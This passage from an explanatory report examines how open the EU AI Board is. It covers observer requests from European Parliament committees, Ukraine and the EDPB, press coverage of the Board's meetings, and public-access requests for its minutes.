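National archives are another possible source. The European Commission's AI Office sent its letter of 2 April 2025 about the sub-group on the rules to the member states' ambassadors "by email only", but the letter can be read in an online copy of Estonia's public document registers. It contains no national position, but a government's reply might become public in the same way.

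### Requests to observe the meetings

Some outsiders have instead sought access to the Board's meetings or sub-groups. At the March 2025 meeting, the Board considered a request for observer status from the secretariats of two European Parliament committees, IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs). After members asked questions and commented, the Board decided "to further analyse the request". It then admitted the network of financial supervisors to its sandbox sub-group by consensus. The minutes give no reason for the different treatment, but the network's request may have been easier to accept because it was only to join a sub-group.

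No later decision on the Parliament's request has turned up. The European Commission's page about the Board lists only the European Data Protection Supervisor and the non-EU countries of the European Economic Area as observers, which suggests that the secretariats never got permanent status. If they had, their staff would have heard which government argued for what, but the duty of confidentiality would have stopped them from publishing it.

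The Parliament has its own channel to the AI Office. It says its working group on the AI Act heard from the drafters of the code on labelling AI-generated content on 4 February 2026, and from Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, about the Digital Omnibus. This gives MEPs the Commission's view of events but not the governments' discussions in the Board.

Ukraine asked to become a permanent observer on the Board and to take part in its sub-groups. *Ukraine asks to join EU AI policy coordinating body, eyes alignment* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the request on 13 June 2025, and member states were to consider it at the Board's next high-level meeting. The Commission's page doesn't list Ukraine as an observer.

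The EDPB applied for observer status in the sandbox sub-group, according to the minutes of a body other than the AI Board. The EDPB's Chair told its members about the application in May 2026. An open search found no public record of the outcome.

### Who has used the minutes

An open search finds no journalism, scholarship or campaign document that cites the Board's minutes. Some may exist behind paywalls or in places search engines don't reach, but the minutes seem to have had few readers outside the institutions.

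Press coverage of the meetings does not show that reporters used the minutes. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel, ban guidelines*, reported on 11 September 2024 that three member states had outlined their governance plans at the previous day's meeting. Bertuzzi almost certainly had another source, because the AI Office was unlikely to have finished the minutes overnight. Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting* also covered that meeting, and described the Board as consisting of representatives of the Commission as well as the member states, although only the member states have seats.

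The clearest sign of public interest is a request for documents about the June 2025 meeting. The profile page *Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun* on AsktheEU, a website for sending such requests to EU institutions, shows that Tiyavorabun asked for the list of attendees and the meeting notes. The Commission's digital department replied on 16 September 2025. The site marks the request "partially successful", so Tiyavorabun presumably received something, but the public summary does not make clear which documents the department released, what it withheld or why.

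The minutes should have existed by then, because the period for drafting and objections would have ended by 6 August if the AI Office met its deadline. The request doesn't prove that they were missing from the register, since Tiyavorabun may not have found them there or may have wanted more detailed notes. Tiyavorabun also asked for documents on whether Hungarian legislation complies with the AI Act, and the Commission refused that request in February 2026.

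People who receive only part of what they ask for can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The process can be slow. In April 2024 a citizen asked Europol, the EU's police agency, for documents that included the minutes of two management board meetings. Europol first refused and later gave partial access, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and made a proposal. Europol's response to the proposal is dated 26 June 2025, more than fourteen months after the request (Europol, 2025).
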